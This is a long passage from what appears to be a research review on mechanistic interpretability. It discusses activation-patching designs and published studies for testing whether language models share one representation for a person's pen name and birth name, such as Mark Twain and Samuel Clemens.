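One alternative is to insert each name's activation in place of the activation for an unrelated person's name. The recipient sentence is about O. Henry, so its answer is "Greensboro", and the margin compares "Hannibal" with "Greensboro". The researcher inserts Twain's activation at each layer in turn, does the same with Clemens's, and plots a curve of recovery scores for each. If the names share a representation, the curves should match from the layer where the model has recognised both names. But they could also match if the model stores a separate copy of the facts for each name, since the activation for "Clemens" would retrieve "Hannibal" from its own copy.

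A link can make the curves differ, depending on where the model looks it up. If the model does this at the final token, it must read "Clemens" from the name, map it to Twain and retrieve Hannibal, all in the layers that remain after the patch. If the researcher inserts the alias's activation at layer 18 of 24, too few layers may remain for these steps. But Twain's activation at layer 18 already contains facts about him that the model can read at the final token. The alias's curve would therefore drop to zero several layers before the main name's.

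If the model looks up the link at the name itself, the two curves will match and won't reveal the link. The imaginary model from earlier, for example, retrieves the link and adds Twain's code in layers 6 to 10. An activation from layer 4 still passes through those layers in its new sentence, and an activation from layer 12 already contains Twain's code. To make the alias miss the link, the researcher can take both names' activations from layer 5 and insert them at progressively later layers. At layer 11, the alias should fail because it has skipped the linking layers, while Twain's activation can still reach the layers that recall his facts. At layer 18, both should fail. If the model instead uses a shared code or separate copies, the two names should stop working at about the same layer.

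An alias that the model recognises slowly would also stop working early in this test. Facts that the model recalls only under the alias can distinguish slow recognition from a missing link. If Clemens's layer-5 activation still produces those facts when inserted at layer 11, the model had already recognised the alias and probably lacked the link. Vectors also change in length from layer to layer, so the researcher should rescale the transplanted activation to a typical length for its new layer and check that activations from other main names still work after the same move.

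One-sided facts are also useful with ordinary swaps. Suppose the model recalls Twain's steamboat licence only under "Clemens" and a daughter's name only under "Twain". If the names have separate copies, each activation should carry only its own fact into O. Henry's slot. If a reliable link leads only from the alias to the main name, nearly all one-sided facts should be stored with the alias, and Twain's activation would not carry them. If the two names share one complete code, there should be no stable one-sided facts. The model might also combine a shared code with a small extra record for the alias. In that case, a partial swap from "Twain" might restore the daughter's name without erasing the steamboat licence.

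The remaining design reuses one activation for many questions. A researcher saves Clemens's activation from a sentence without a question, then inserts it into prompts about O. Henry's hometown, year of birth, wife and best-known book. An activation that identifies the man should change all these answers to Twain's. If the only answers that change are those the model gets right when asked about Clemens directly, the result is consistent with separate copies. With a shared code or a working link, either all the answers should change or none should, except on questions the model tends to get wrong under any name.

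| Swap | Shared code | Link | Separate copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twain's whole activation into a Clemens prompt that fails | Restores the answer | Restores the answer | Restores the answer |
| Each name's activation into O. Henry's slot, same layer | Matching curves | Matching curves, or the alias stops working earlier if the link is used at the final token | Matching curves for facts learned under both names |
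| Early activations inserted at later layers | Both names stop working at about the same layer | The alias stops working first if the link is used at the name | Both names stop working at about the same layer |
| One-sided facts in O. Henry's slot | Few or none exist | Mostly facts that only the alias brings | Each name brings only its own |
| One alias activation, many questions | Answers change as a group | Answers change as a group if the link works | Only facts learned under the alias |

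### Changing the person or only the description

A swap from "O. Henry" to "Twain" changes both the man and the name, so it can't show which of the two the activation represents. Song and colleagues faced a similar problem with questions such as "Is the red circle to the left or right of the blue square?" They presented the scene to three models that process both images and text, either as a picture or as an equivalent description. The text-only models on which these were built received only the description. Each question had two altered versions, both of which reversed the correct answer. One switched the positions of the objects, and the other kept the scene the same but asked where the square was relative to the circle.

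When the objects swapped places, the most effective position to patch was the part of the prompt that presented the scene in early layers, the words for the objects in the question in middle layers, and the final token in late layers. Patching the objects' names in a written description restored the right answer in up to 95% of cases in the image-and-text models and 73% in the text-only ones. When only the question changed, patching the scene had no effect. This was guaranteed, because the scene comes before the question and has identical activations in both versions, but it is a useful check that the method works.

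Song and colleagues then separated the two kinds of information in the activations. To isolate location, they took the activation for each object, subtracted the average for objects of the same colour and shape, and averaged what remained over all objects in the same place, which gave a vector for each location. They then added the difference between two of these vectors to the activations at the objects' names in the question, leaving the scene unchanged. This reversed up to 75 to 94% of answers with images and 46 to 65% in the text-only models. Random vectors of the same length had much less effect. A different direction tracked which object the question asked about. Shifting the activations the wrong way along it made the models' answers worse than shifting them along unrelated directions did.

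Paperno reads this as a testable version of Frege's distinction, in which an object's location belongs to the object itself and its role in the question belongs to the way the sentence presents it. The parallel is loose, since reversing a question about two objects isn't the same as giving one object two names, but the design carries over well. For names, one pair of prompts would change the person, from O. Henry to Twain, and ask about his hometown. The other pair would change only the name, from "Samuel Clemens" to "Mark Twain", and use the earlier question about the cover of *Huckleberry Finn*. Both changes alter the right answer, so a researcher can see which parts of the activation matter for each.

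The recipe for location vectors needs one change, which is to estimate the vectors from pen names only and then test them on birth names. Averaging each writer's activations over both of his names, after subtracting the average across writers, would produce a vector that contains something from each name even if the two names' activations had nothing in common.

### Choosing tokens, layers and directions

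"Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" may not have the same number of tokens. The strictest solution is to discard pairs that don't match. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which studies how models use parts of drug names as shortcuts, keeps only sets of prompts in which both the names and the whole prompts have equal numbers of tokens. It also requires the versions with real and invented names to differ by more than 0.1 in probability before patching, which leaves 168 sets. Pen names that pass a knowledge test are already scarce, so discarding mismatched pairs may leave too few to study.

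Researchers can swap only the last token for names of any length, but this leaves "Samuel" in the recipient sentence, where the swapped token and later tokens can still attend to it. If swapping the whole name succeeds but swapping only the last token fails in pairs of equal length, the earlier tokens matter. For pairs of unequal length, researchers can swap the last token and block later tokens from attending to the rest of the name, as Geva and colleagues blocked attention in their tests of recall.

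The leftover tokens also affect the choice between swapping at one layer and at several. After a swap at layer 10, attention at layers 11 and 12 can bring information from "Samuel" back into the swapped position and partly undo the change. Replacing the activation at every layer from 10 to 15 prevents this. Gopal and colleagues found that swaps across a band of middle layers changed answers that single-layer swaps rarely changed. But the later activations in a band may already contain a link or a fact that the donor run retrieved at layer 13, so a successful band only roughly locates the computation. It therefore makes sense to test single layers first and widen to a band only if single-layer swaps are too weak.

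Swaps should also run in both directions. If the model recalls "Hannibal" for "Mark Twain" but not for "Clemens", and Twain's activation restores the answer in a Clemens sentence, then Clemens's activation should remove it from a Twain sentence. If only the first swap changes the answer, the model has a second source for it, such as the other tokens of "Mark Twain". For a fact recalled only under "Clemens", the roles are reversed.

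Finally, a researcher can replace the whole vector or only part of it. Let P be the projection onto a chosen subspace, a set of directions in the activation. The patched activation is then

h′ = h(recipient) + P[h(donor) − h(recipient)]

which takes the chosen directions from the donor and everything else from the recipient. Partial swaps can separate hypotheses that whole-vector swaps can't. Suppose the researcher finds the directions that distinguish one person from another using main names only, then copies just those directions from "Clemens" into O. Henry's slot. With a shared code, this should produce "Hannibal" as soon as the model has read the alias. With a link at the name, it should work only after the linking layers. With separate copies it should fail in early layers, though it may succeed later, if the model writes "Hannibal" into both activations in the same form. Partial swaps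 are also the easiest to misinterpret.

### When the donor supplies the answer

Swapping the activation at the final token in a late layer nearly always changes the answer, as Agarwal's experiment with capitals showed, but by then the activation contains the answer and not the person. Inserting it into a different question shows this. If a late activation from "Mark Twain grew up in the town of" makes the model answer "Hannibal" when asked for O. Henry's most famous book, the activation contained the name of the town rather than a representation of Twain.

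The last token of the name is a safer place to swap because it can't attend to a question that comes after it. In "The hometown of Mark Twain is", the question comes first and the token can attend to it, so the name should precede the question in both sentences. Even then, the activation contains many facts about Twain by the middle layers, and a swap may transfer those facts without any code that unites them. Success across many questions rules out a single stored answer, but only swaps in layers before the model has added the facts can distinguish a code from a collection of facts.

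### When the donor only signals a familiar name

Twain's activation may also restore recall without supplying any information about Twain. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signals of whether a model recognises a name. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked two Gemma 2 models about each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then examined the last token of each name using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a few active directions from a large learned set.

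Some of these directions were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. They distinguished the two across all four entity types, most clearly in the middle layers. The direction for known entities responded to "Michael Jordan", and the one for unknown entities responded to "Michael Joordan". Llama 3.1 8B had similar directions.

These directions also affect the model's behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity direction in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also refused a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-entity direction made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The unknown-entity direction works partly by suppressing the attention heads that normally move facts from the name to the final token.

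"Samuel Clemens" could fail for this reason. Its activation might already lead to Hannibal, but the heads that should fetch the fact don't, because the model treats the name as unfamiliar. Patching in Twain's activation would then restore the answer by making the name register as familiar. The alias would already have access to the facts, whether through a shared code, a link or its own copy, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the restored answer that this access was missing.

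The direct control changes only the familiarity signal, which a researcher can estimate from other people's names and set in "Clemens" to its level in "Twain". If "Hannibal" appears, the fact was already available. The opposite control inserts Twain's activation but keeps the familiarity signal at its level in "Clemens". If "Hannibal" still appears, the patch must have transferred something else. It also helps to insert activations from unrelated people, as Gopal and colleagues did, and to choose people as famous as Twain. If O. Henry's activation raises "Hannibal" over "Boston" as much as Twain's does, Twain's identity isn't responsible. None of these controls is perfect, because familiarity may not lie in one direction. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, for instance, found that it overlaps with how recently the model learned a name.

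### When a partial swap opens an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a swap along a single direction can succeed even if the model never uses that direction. Its simplest example is a network that copies its input. The network turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first number plus 2 times the second plus the third. The first number varies with x but doesn't affect the output. The second would strongly affect the output, but it is always zero, so the network copies x through the third number alone.

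With an input of 1 as the recipient and 5 as the donor, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping only along the diagonal between the first two numbers raises each of them by 2 and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the donor's. The swap used the difference in the first number, which the model ignores, to change the second number, which affects the output but is 0 for both inputs. Similarly, a direction that seems to carry Twain's identity from "Clemens" might combine a difference the model ignores with a component that can affect the output but that the model doesn't normally use.

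Makelov and colleagues found a realistic case of the problem in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and breaks off as John is handing someone some milk, the model continues with "Mary". They searched for a direction that encodes the order of the two names, and scored each swap by how much of the model's preference for the right name it removed, so 100% means no preference remains. One direction inside an MLP layer scored 46.7%. They then removed the part of it that the layer's output weights map to zero, and the score fell to 13.5%. Removing that part shouldn't matter if the model really uses the direction. For a direction in the residual stream, the score fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They concluded that swaps in the residual stream, where a researcher would compare "Twain" and "Clemens", are less prone to the problem.

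Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion" for what they see as real facts about how a network represents information. They argue that a direction can fail the removal test even when the network uses it. In the copying network, they apply the test to the third number, which alone produces the output. Removing the part that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

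That number depends on whether the remaining vector is rescaled. The vector is shorter than 1, and Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction of length 1. Rescaling it brings the output back to 5, so the third number passes. But the misleading diagonal reduces to the same direction when treated the same way, so it also gives 5. The copying network is therefore too small for the test to distinguish a good direction from a bad one, and the GPT-2 results are better evidence.

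Wu and colleagues' other objections matter more for research on names. The MLP direction scored 46.7%, but the swap changed only 4.2% of the answers. (If the two runs had equal and opposite margins, 46.7% on that scale would be a recovery score of about 0.23.) Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so three effects of this size could together change it. Wu and colleagues also criticise a related test on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts. A direction fitted that way can simply force one particular answer.

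The two groups agree on much in practice. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name order, the residual-stream direction changed about 70% of answers and the MLP direction about 4%. To study Twain and Clemens, a researcher should look in the residual stream, fit the directions on many people, test them on others, and count changed answers. Removing the parts that later components ignore is still worth trying, because a collapse in the effect would be a warning sign.

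### When the patched activation is one the model never produces

A partial swap joins pieces of two activations, and the result may be unlike anything the model produces itself. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this can happen for nearly any shape of natural range. They also tested three common methods in language models and found that the altered activations were further from natural ones than natural ones were from each other in each case.

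Often this is harmless, because later layers ignore the unusual part. But Grant and colleagues built a network in which it produces a false result. The network sorts inputs into classes A and B. A standard way of patching is to add the average difference between the classes to a B input. In one case this turns (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network classifies as A. The change is caused by one unit in the next layer that is inactive for every natural A and B input, so the patch produces the predicted answer by a mechanism the network never uses to recognise A.

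A researcher might similarly add the average difference between main names and aliases to the activation for "Clemens" and see the model output "Hannibal". To interpret that output, they would need to know whether the modified activation resembles a real activation for a name. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched activations are from natural ones and testing the same patch in several contexts, since a patch may look harmless in one sentence and cause errors in another. Another control is to move the patched activation to the nearest point within the natural range, which makes the false result disappear in their example. They also trained partial swaps to stay close to natural activations with the intended properties. This reduced the divergence in a Llama-based model without lowering accuracy, but they caution that it doesn't guarantee that hidden routes are removed.

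Whole-vector swaps have a milder version of the problem. The activation for "Twain" is natural in its own sentence but not next to "Samuel". The simplest check is to replace the activation for "Clemens" with one for "Clemens" from another sentence. If that alone disturbs the model's answer, the procedure causes damage unrelated to the other name.

### When a learned map does the matching

If a direct swap from "Clemens" fails, a researcher may suspect that the model represents aliases in different coordinates from main names, as in the example of the four rotated writers. They could train a map to convert alias activations into the form of main-name activations, then swap in the result. However, a flexible enough map will make the swap succeed regardless of how the model represents aliases.

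Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study a general method in which a researcher maps activations into new coordinates, swaps some of them and maps the result back. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any algorithm that performs a network's task, some map makes the network appear to follow it. The main assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. The map can then use the activations to identify the input and produce whatever activation leads to the desired answer.

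They tested the idea on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With flexible non-linear maps, swaps produced the predicted answer essentially 100% of the time, even in untrained models with random weights. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The non-linear maps failed on names they had not been trained on, which suggests that they had memorised the training names.

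Even a linear map from "Clemens" to "Twain" could memorise its pairs, just as a linear probe can memorise labels. The test therefore has to use people who were not in the map's training data. The researcher should also train the same kind of map on a randomly initialised model and on shuffled pairs, such as "Clemens" with "O. Henry".

A linear map that passes these tests doesn't establish that the two names share a code. The map would also work if the model stored two separate sets of records with the same arrangement, since it could learn the conversion from other people's names. The model has no access to the researcher's map when it answers a question about Samuel Clemens, so if it retrieves Hannibal from a code that both names share, swapping their activations should work without the map.

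## What published swaps between names have found

The published swaps closest to the Twain question replace a name with its form in another script or language, rather than a pen name with a birth name. Most use small open models released between 2020 and early 2025, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### Two names in two scripts

Gopal and colleagues collected 601 pairs of names, each matching a person's main name with an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. For example, one pair matches the Indian independence leader Subhas Chandra Bose with Netaji. Every pair is written in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024, whether the two names belonged to one person, and changed only the script of the names.

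When the question was in Marathi, the model recognised 35.1% of the true pairs in Latin script and 8.5% in Devanagari. It rejected at least 98% of the false pairs in either script. When the question was in English, it recognised more of the true pairs, 56.3% in Latin script and 28.2% in Devanagari, but the gap between scripts was similar. Only 13 of the pairs were labelled as pseudonyms, the category that would include Mark Twain. With Marathi questions, the model recognised 17.9% of those in Latin script and none in Devanagari.

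The gap between scripts was largest for the 58 least similar pairs of names, at 31.3 percentage points, and smallest for the most similar pairs, at 21.3. Letter matching alone doesn't explain this, because pairs whose names look different would then lose little from a change of script. The familiarity of a spelling seems to matter more. The usual Latin spelling brought a reliable improvement, but converting the Devanagari names to Latin letters by rule, which turns George Eliot into "jorja iliyata", did not.

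The model's activations contain more information than can be seen in its answers. When the false pairs also looked alike, a probe trained only on Latin-script names scored 0.908 on Devanagari names, against 0.796 for the spelling classifier. But both did badly on pairs whose names have little in common, like Twain and Clemens. Of the 120 true pairs held back for testing, 18 were of this kind, and the probe recognised 39% of them, against 22% for the spelling classifier.

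Most of the missing accuracy comes from the model's bias toward answering no. Moving its threshold raised balanced accuracy in Marathi to 0.879, closing 87% of the gap to the best probe. That probe read the activation at the second name and scored 0.933. The bias is even clearer in a further test on 374 of the same people, with names in Malayalam script. Qwen answered yes for 5.3% of the true pairs, yet its margin ranked a true pair above a false one about 92.5% of the time. In Latin script the figure was 99%, so the unfamiliar script also makes the pairs harder to tell apart.

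### Where a swap changes the verdict

Each swap copied activations from a donor prompt with at least one name in Latin script into a recipient prompt about the same pair with both names in Devanagari. The swap therefore changes how a name is written, but never replaces an alias with a main name. Strict selection left only 12 to 24 pairs for testing in each language. The table gives the average change in the margin for "yes" over layers 10 to 18, with 95% intervals in the last row.

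| Activation swapped | Marathi question (12 pairs) | Hindi question (15 pairs) | English question (24 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.27 |
| Second name | 2.66 | 3.16 | 2.85 |
| Question mark | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Final token | 1.26 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Second name, advantage of the right person over a wrong one | 2.09 (0.41 to 3.84) | −0.51 (−2.06 to 1.08) | 0.70 (−0.21 to 1.54) |

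Swaps at the second name matter only within a narrow range of layers. Across all 53 qualifying Marathi pairs, including those used to develop the method, the gain from these swaps rose from 0.6 at layer 10 to 6.2 at layer 16. By layer 18 it had fallen back to 0.6, and swaps at the question mark and the final token had become much more effective.

The swap's effect depended on the familiar Latin spelling of the names, and the language of the donor's question made little difference. At the best layer, a donor with an English question and Latin names raised the Marathi margin by 6.26, compared with 5.97 for a donor with a Marathi question. A donor with an English question and Devanagari names raised it by only 0.11.

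These gains rarely changed an answer on their own. Swapping the second name at layer 16 corrected none of the 12 Marathi answers and 2 of the 24 English ones. Gopal and colleagues corrected 50% of the answers in Marathi, 60% in Hindi and 71% in English when they swapped both names and the question mark across layers 12 to 17. With 12 pairs, one answer changes the result by 8 percentage points, so the differences between languages mean little.

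### Why this locates a comparison

The model can first compare the two names at the second one, because the first name's tokens can't attend to anything after them. When Gopal and colleagues reversed the order of the names, the effect stayed with the second position, regardless of whether the main name or the alias was there. In Marathi, swapping at the second position raised the margin by 4.79 in the original order and 3.78 in the reversed one.

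They also copied the attention and MLP contributions separately at the second name, over successive layers. Attention raised the Marathi margin by up to 5.41 and the MLPs by 0.51, which suggests that most of the correction comes from information gathered from other tokens. This isn't conclusive for Qwen, since Choe and colleagues found that attention also contributes heavily to factual recall in that family.

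The wrong-person control, which is more revealing, took the second name's activation from a prompt about somebody else's pair of names. The margin for "yes" rose in all three languages, by an average of 0.70 in Marathi, 2.08 in Hindi and 0.86 in English over layers 8 to 20. It should have fallen if the activation identified only the person, because the swap would have left the prompt with names of two different people. The activation evidently carries something like "these two names match", which has the same effect in a prompt about a different person.

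The right person's activation had a clear advantage only in Marathi. When all the qualifying pairs are pooled, including some that had influenced the choice of layers, the advantage is also clear in English, at 0.76 (0.33 to 1.22), but remains close to zero in Hindi. There may be an effect specific to the person, but the test samples are too small to establish its size.

Gopal and colleagues then built 600 invented people from parts of real Marathi names, so the model had no stored identity to retrieve. Swaps at the second name still raised the margin by 0.74, compared with 2.15 for real people, and swaps at the first name again had no effect. The smaller effect is hard to interpret because Qwen rejected almost every invented pair and only a quarter of the Marathi donor prompts produced the right answer, so many of the swapped activations came from prompts the model had answered wrongly.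 Still, it shows that the model also uses this position when it has no stored identity for the person.

A model could make this kind of comparison under any of the three arrangements. If "Subhas Chandra Bose" and "Netaji" lead to a shared code, the model can check that the codes match. If it stores a linking fact, it can recall at "Netaji" that this is Bose and find his name earlier in the prompt. If it has separate copies, it might detect that both names come with the same birthplace, profession and dates. The model only has to answer yes or no, and never has to recall a fact about Bose. Testing recall would require inserting the activation for "Netaji" into a question about another politician's birthplace and seeing whether the answer changed to Bose's.

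### One direction and a steering vector

Swapping the activation along just one direction, out of several thousand, produced about half the correction that swapping the whole activation did. To find this direction, Gopal and colleagues calculated which small change to the second name's activation would raise the margin fastest for each of a set of training pairs, then averaged the results. At layer 16, swapping only along this direction raised the margin by 1.30 in Marathi and 2.65 in English, compared with 2.54 and 4.90 for the whole activation.

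Swapping the direction used by a probe for "same person" had almost no effect, with a change of −0.01 in both languages. The model may still use that direction, because a swap can transfer only what differs between donor and recipient, and both prompts contain a true pair. Probes usually classify such pairs as "same person" even where the model answers wrongly, so the two prompts may have differed little along that direction.

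The direction that worked doesn't seem to be specific to any one person. In all nine comparisons, moving the activation by an amount taken from another pair worked about as well as moving it by the pair's own amount, although each comparison had only 10 to 23 people. When Gopal and colleagues added the direction more strongly across layers 12 to 17, the model began to accept false pairs too. On the pairs reserved for choosing settings, it rejected 98.3% of false pairs at a strength of 1, 39.2% at 2 and 0.8% at 3.

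Their best-known result uses a different vector, which needs no donor for the pair being tested. They measured how the second name's activation changed when either name switched to Latin script, averaged these changes over 361 training pairs, and added the result at layers 12 to 17. The share of true pairs that Qwen recognised in Marathi rose from 6.5% to 33.5%, and it still rejected 98.5% of the false ones. (The starting figure differs from 8.5% because it covers only the 120 test people.)

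Two controls suggest that the vector mostly makes the model more likely to say yes, rather than restoring its ability to connect the names. Adding a constant to the margin, without changing the activations, raised recognition to 31.2%. The vector also raised recognition for names already in Latin script, from 34.0% to 62.9%. It did improve the ranking of true over false pairs for two of the three wordings, so a small part of the gain may come from better discrimination.

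Results from other models of the same period only partly match those from Qwen. In Gemma-2-2b with Marathi questions, swaps at the question mark had more effect than swaps at the second name, and a wrong person's activation worked about four-fifths as well as the right person's. Only 15 pairs qualified in Llama-3.1-8B, all with English questions, and the effects were small. In Mistral-Small-24B, swaps at the second name again had more effect than swaps at the first, but the effects were much smaller than in Qwen and peaked relatively earlier in the network. The right person's activation worked better than a wrong person's in English but not in Marathi.

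### Recalling a fact from a name in another language

Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, tested recall directly by taking English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and replacing only the subject with its name in one of 52 other languages. They compared the model's most likely answers to the two versions, giving more weight to higher-ranked answers. The score measures agreement, so a model that gives the same wrong answers to both versions scores well. As a baseline, they removed the subject entirely, which shows how much agreement comes from guessing a typical answer to the rest of the sentence.

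They studied three kinds of model. Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, process text from left to right, like the models discussed so far. XLM-R, from around 2020, processes a whole sentence at once and fills in a blank. The mT0 models, from 2022, have one part that processes the whole sentence and another that generates text. In XLM-R and the first part of mT0, the activation at a name can include information from the words after it, so a swap there would be harder to interpret than in Llama.

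Answers agreed less when the subject's name came from a language unlike English, and in XLM-R and Llama a difference in script had the largest effect. In the small Llama model, agreement for dissimilar languages declined steadily with depth. In the 8-billion-parameter model, agreement recovered from the middle layers on, then fell again at the last layer. In XLM-R and mT0, the gap in agreement between similar and dissimilar languages narrowed at certain layers and widened again later.

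CKA, which compares how two sets of activations are arranged, changed differently across the layers. It fell until the middle layers in most of the XLM-R and mT0 models, stayed fairly steady in the small Llama model, and rose until the middle layers in the larger Llama model. For Arabic and Tamil, two of the dissimilar languages, CKA was not much higher than when the sentence had no subject. Ai and colleagues conclude that similar activations may be necessary for consistent answers but aren't sufficient. Even a high score would not have shown that the two names lead to the same code, because CKA ignores rotation.

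They also estimated how much each neuron in the MLP layers contributed to the correct answer. The difference in these contributions between the English and mixed sentences had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.71 with consistency, depending on the model. To test for a causal effect, they copied the neurons' activations from the English sentence into the mixed one at four or five layers where the difference was large. This made answers more consistent in the larger mT0 and XLM-R models but not in the smaller ones. In Llama, it had an effect in the 1-billion-parameter model but not in the 8-billion-parameter one.

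The patch covered every token in the sentence, not just the name, so it could have carried the answer itself to the final token, as late swaps tend to do. The result therefore can't show that the two names share anything. The patch also matched tokens by position, so if a name took more tokens in Tamil than in English, the words after it would no longer line up. Either problem could affect some models more than others, which makes the reversal between families hard to explain.

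Ai and colleagues compared training methods, which may help explain how connections between names arise. They tested XLM-R after extra training, either on text in which entities' names were replaced by their names in other languages or on explicitly matching words with their translations. Both versions were much more consistent than the original model, especially for languages in other scripts. Instruction tuning gave no comparable gain. By analogy, a model might connect "Samuel Clemens" with Twain more reliably if its training text used both names in otherwise similar sentences, but Ai and colleagues did not test two names in one language.

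### Swapping the concept and keeping the language

The best evidence for a representation shared between words comes from translation. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B (2023) five example translations followed by a word to translate. In one experiment, the model translated a word such as "book" from German to Italian in the donor run, and another, such as "lemon", from French to Chinese in the recipient run. They copied the final token's activation from the donor run to the recipient run, one layer at a time, and found three stages.

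| Layer of the swap | The model's output | What the swap changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Nothing |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian | The language |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian | The language and the concept |

In the middle stage, the final token already holds the output language but not yet the concept, so a swap can change one without the other. Agarwal found a similar order in recall and other fill-in-the-blank tasks, where the relation appeared at the final token 10 to 16 tested layers before the entity did. However, Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues (2025) observed the concept arriving before the language when models recalled facts.

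To change the concept but keep the language, Dumas and colleagues moved the swap to the last token of the word being translated. They replaced its activation at a chosen layer and every later layer. When the replacement started at any layer from 0 to 15, the recipient usually produced "book" in Chinese, which was not the correct answer to either prompt.

This result fits two explanations. The German word for "book" might lead to a concept that is independent of language, or to a German concept that the model knows how to translate into Chinese. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept over five source prompts, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Suppose each activation is a sum

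h(book, language) = c(book) + s(language)

where c is the concept and s is whatever depends on the language. The average then keeps c(book) intact and blends the five language parts. If the concept and the language were inseparable, they argued, the average would be a confusing mixture that the model could not translate.

An activation averaged over several languages worked better than one from a single language. Averaging over different prompts with the same two languages gave no improvement, so the gain doesn't come just from averaging out differences between the example translations. Averaging over languages also helped in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. In a further test, models given an averaged activation defined the concept about as well as when they were prompted with the word itself.

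Averaging doesn't rule out separate copies, though. Suppose five activations each lead by their own route to the Chinese word for "book". If later layers respond roughly in proportion to what they receive, the average would send a fifth of the usual signal down each route, and the five would add up to the same answer. Errors specific to one language would partly cancel. An average of the activations for "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" could produce "Hannibal" in the same way, even if the model had learned the hometown separately for each name.

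The swaps also don't show at which layer the words begin to share a representation. A swap that starts at layer 0 also replaces all the later activations, including anything the donor run computed at layer 10. The result would look the same if the German word first produced a German-specific representation and only later a shared one.

### From lemons to novelists

Dumas and colleagues used simple words that are easy to picture, and they acknowledge that more complex concepts might behave differently. A general description such as "a sour yellow fruit" is enough to distinguish "lemon" from the other words in the experiment, but "a nineteenth-century American writer" describes O. Henry as well as Twain. A swap between "book" and "lemon" can therefore succeed by transferring just a broad meaning, which would not be enough for a swap between Twain and O. Henry.

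The two cases also differ in training data. Words for everyday objects occur often in every major language, in similar contexts. "Samuel Clemens" is much rarer than "Mark Twain" and probably appears in different kinds of text, such as biographies, so a model has less opportunity to learn that the two names are used alike.

The task is different too. Translating "book" means producing another word for the same thing, like giving Clemens's pen name, and doesn't require any facts about books. A model could pass the same test with names by using a stored link between them, even if it had no shared representation from which to retrieve his boyhood home, Hannibal.

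The design would still adapt well to names, with pen names and birth names replacing the two languages. One prompt would give examples of pen names turned into birth names and end with "Mark Twain". The other would turn birth names into pen names and end with "William Sidney Porter". If swapping activations at the last token of the name made the model answer the first prompt with O. Henry's birth name instead of Twain's, the swap would have changed the person but kept the kind of name requested. Asking about O. Henry's hometown after the swap would test whether the same activation also supports recall.

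### Swaps within one language

A brief search of papers published since June 2025 found no study that swaps activations between two names of one person within a single language, though one may exist. The closest result was *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, which studies single neurons for particular entities. It intervenes on recall but doesn't transfer anything from one name to another.

Its method uses prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama". For each of 200 well-known entities, it finds the MLP neuron whose activity at the last token of the name is most strongly and consistently unusual. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in layers 0 to 5. Reversing the sign of Obama's neuron and tripling its strength reduced the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons,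 131 passed checks for an effect specific to their entity.

Switching on a single neuron could also make the model recall facts about an entity. The experiment replaced the entity's name in a question with "X", gave "X" the average activation for an entity, and then switched on one neuron. On 109 questions the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five next words 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% with either the average activation alone or another entity's neuron. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because the strength of the neuron was chosen separately for each entity, from settings of up to 200 times its usual distance from the average.

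The study tested variants of only a few names, such as "Barack Obama" and "FBI", and for these it only located the neuron each variant led to. If variants with no words in common led to the same neuron, that would be good evidence for an early shared code. Researchers still need to suppress the neuron found with one name and ask for facts under another, or set it to the level it reaches under the alias and see which facts return.

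Some of the neurons in the study may respond to a particular word rather than to an entity's identity. The same neuron ranked first for Madrid and for the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another was shared by Troy and Helen of Troy. These are different entities whose names end in the same word. Names that share no word, such as "Twain" and "Clemens", would avoid this problem, but Mark Twain's neuron, in layer 1, was among the 69 that failed the checks.

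## Testing for a stored link between the names

If a model stores the fact that Samuel Clemens is Mark Twain, it needs two steps to complete "Samuel Clemens grew up in the town of", one from Clemens to Twain and one from Twain to Hannibal. Researchers mostly study two-step recall with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". To answer "Yoko Ono", a model must first identify the performer as John Lennon, who is called the bridge entity because he links the two steps but the prompt never names him. In the Clemens prompt, the bridge entity is the same man under the name Mark Twain.

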